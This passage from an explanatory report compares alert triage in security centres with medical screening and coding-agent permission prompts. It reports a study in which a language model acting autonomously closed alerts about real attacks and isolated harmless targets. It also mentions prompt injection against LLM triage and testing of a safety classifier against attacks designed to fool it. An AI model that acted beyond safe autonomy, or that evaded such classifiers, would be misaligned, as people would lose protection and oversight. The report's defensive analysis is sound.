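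Most of these researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Feedzai (2025) released a newer version of the dataset, with tools for simulating more analysts. Until someone repeats the comparison with real analysts, assigning cases at random is a sensible default. It also gives every analyst a similar mix of cases, which makes their results easier to compare.

### How these queues differ from screening

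#### Opponents adapt

Unlike a tumour, an intruder can learn what a security centre closes automatically and imitate it to avoid review. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts write blanket rules to suppress alerts, which leaves blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

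Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk to AACT low because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity so consistently that analysts themselves labelled it benign, and would more likely try to avoid setting off an alert. This is a fair point about outsiders who can't see what the system closes, but an attacker can also make an intrusion look like harmless activity that already triggers alerts. For example, an intruder at Banstola and colleagues' university who used the same connection service as the students would produce the same alert.

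Language models add another weakness, because attackers can write part of the text that the model reads and hide instructions in it. This technique is known as prompt injection, and Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing for it.

A centre can give every exclusion an expiry date and send analysts a random share of each type of closed alert, so that no type is completely safe for an attacker to imitate.

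#### Analysts' decisions become the labels

In a security centre, the analyst's decision is usually the only label an alert gets, whereas in radiology a biopsy can show that the reader was wrong. The next model is trained on the analysts' decisions. If the filter's closures also counted as labels, that model would learn to repeat them. Turcotte and colleagues prevent this by leaving automatically closed alerts out of the training data, except for the sample that people reviewed.

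That doesn't protect the system from analysts' mistakes. AACT completely missed two incidents, both because analysts had labelled alerts wrongly. Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to experienced analysts, and to labels on which several analysts agree. But if all the analysts tend to make the same mistake, the filter will repeat it and still look accurate, because an audit by the same analysts will confirm its decisions.

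The labels can also look more reliable than they are. In 26 of Banstola and colleagues' 108 tickets, analysts deleted the model's expression of uncertainty before filing the report. A model trained on those reports would learn to treat the cases as clear. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for outside contractors, where analysts forward doubtful alarms for fear of missing something. A filter trained on their labels would learn to forward doubtful alarms too.

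When a bank screens applications for fraud, it may never find out that it declined an honest one, but the loss from accepting a fraudulent one will probably reveal that mistake.

#### Harm is unequal

A programme can treat most missed cancers alike when it sets a threshold, but a fraud may cost $200 or $100,000. Reviewing an alert is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance the alert is true, *s* is the chance an analyst recognises a true alert, *L* is the loss a prompt response would prevent, and *r* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $6 and analysts recognise 90% of true alerts. An alert about a possible loss of $100,000 is worth reviewing if the chance that it is true exceeds one in 15,000. For a loss of $200, the chance must exceed one in 30. If both alerts had the same score threshold, analysts would waste time on small cases or miss large ones.

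Transaction size alone is a poor guide to the loss. Analysts in the money-mule study pointed out that some accounts behave suspiciously before any large sum moves. They suggested watching such accounts for a few weeks instead of closing the alert or investigating it at once.

Automatic responses to alerts can also cause harm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated 73 attack cases over two days. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could close alerts and isolate computers or users by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 to six a day. But only 17 attacks were contained, because the model had closed alerts about others. Two of its 16 actions a day also affected harmless targets. The paper recommends automatic action only where the model is confident and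 a mistake would do little damage.

Human review can also lower detection if the organisation would otherwise act on every alert, because analysts wrongly dismiss some real attacks. In a simple model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. Raising the share of alerts they review from 12% to 100% cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7% but lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%.

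#### Alerts come in bursts

Screening programmes book their appointments, so they know roughly how many exams will arrive each day. But at Yang and colleagues' centre, the busiest day brought more than five times as many alerts as the quietest. Turcotte and colleagues trace many of the spikes at Sophos to faults such as badly configured rules. *RADAMS* (2021) describes another cause, attacks that flood analysts with alerts to use up their attention, and proposes choosing alerts according to how much attention analysts have left.

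In the example above, a day with three times the usual alerts would leave 11,700 in the queue after filtering. The 108 analysts who can review the whole queue on a normal day would get through only a third of it. Raising the closing threshold on such days is risky, because an attacker could start a flood of alerts to get a real one closed. It is safer to merge repeated alerts, review the rest in order of expected loss, and keep the unread ones open until the flood has passed.

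### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, create a similar queue for their users. Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automatic classifier that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

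Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The published counts are enough to build a joint-error table.

| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
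|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Blocking every command flagged by either would have raised the total only to 89.6%, so these testers added almost nothing to the filter. Their performance also fell during a session, from stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits both fatigue and the low-prevalence effect.

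The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The experiment didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to fool it.

Users pay more attention to the plans Claude Code presents for approval than to its permission prompts, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.
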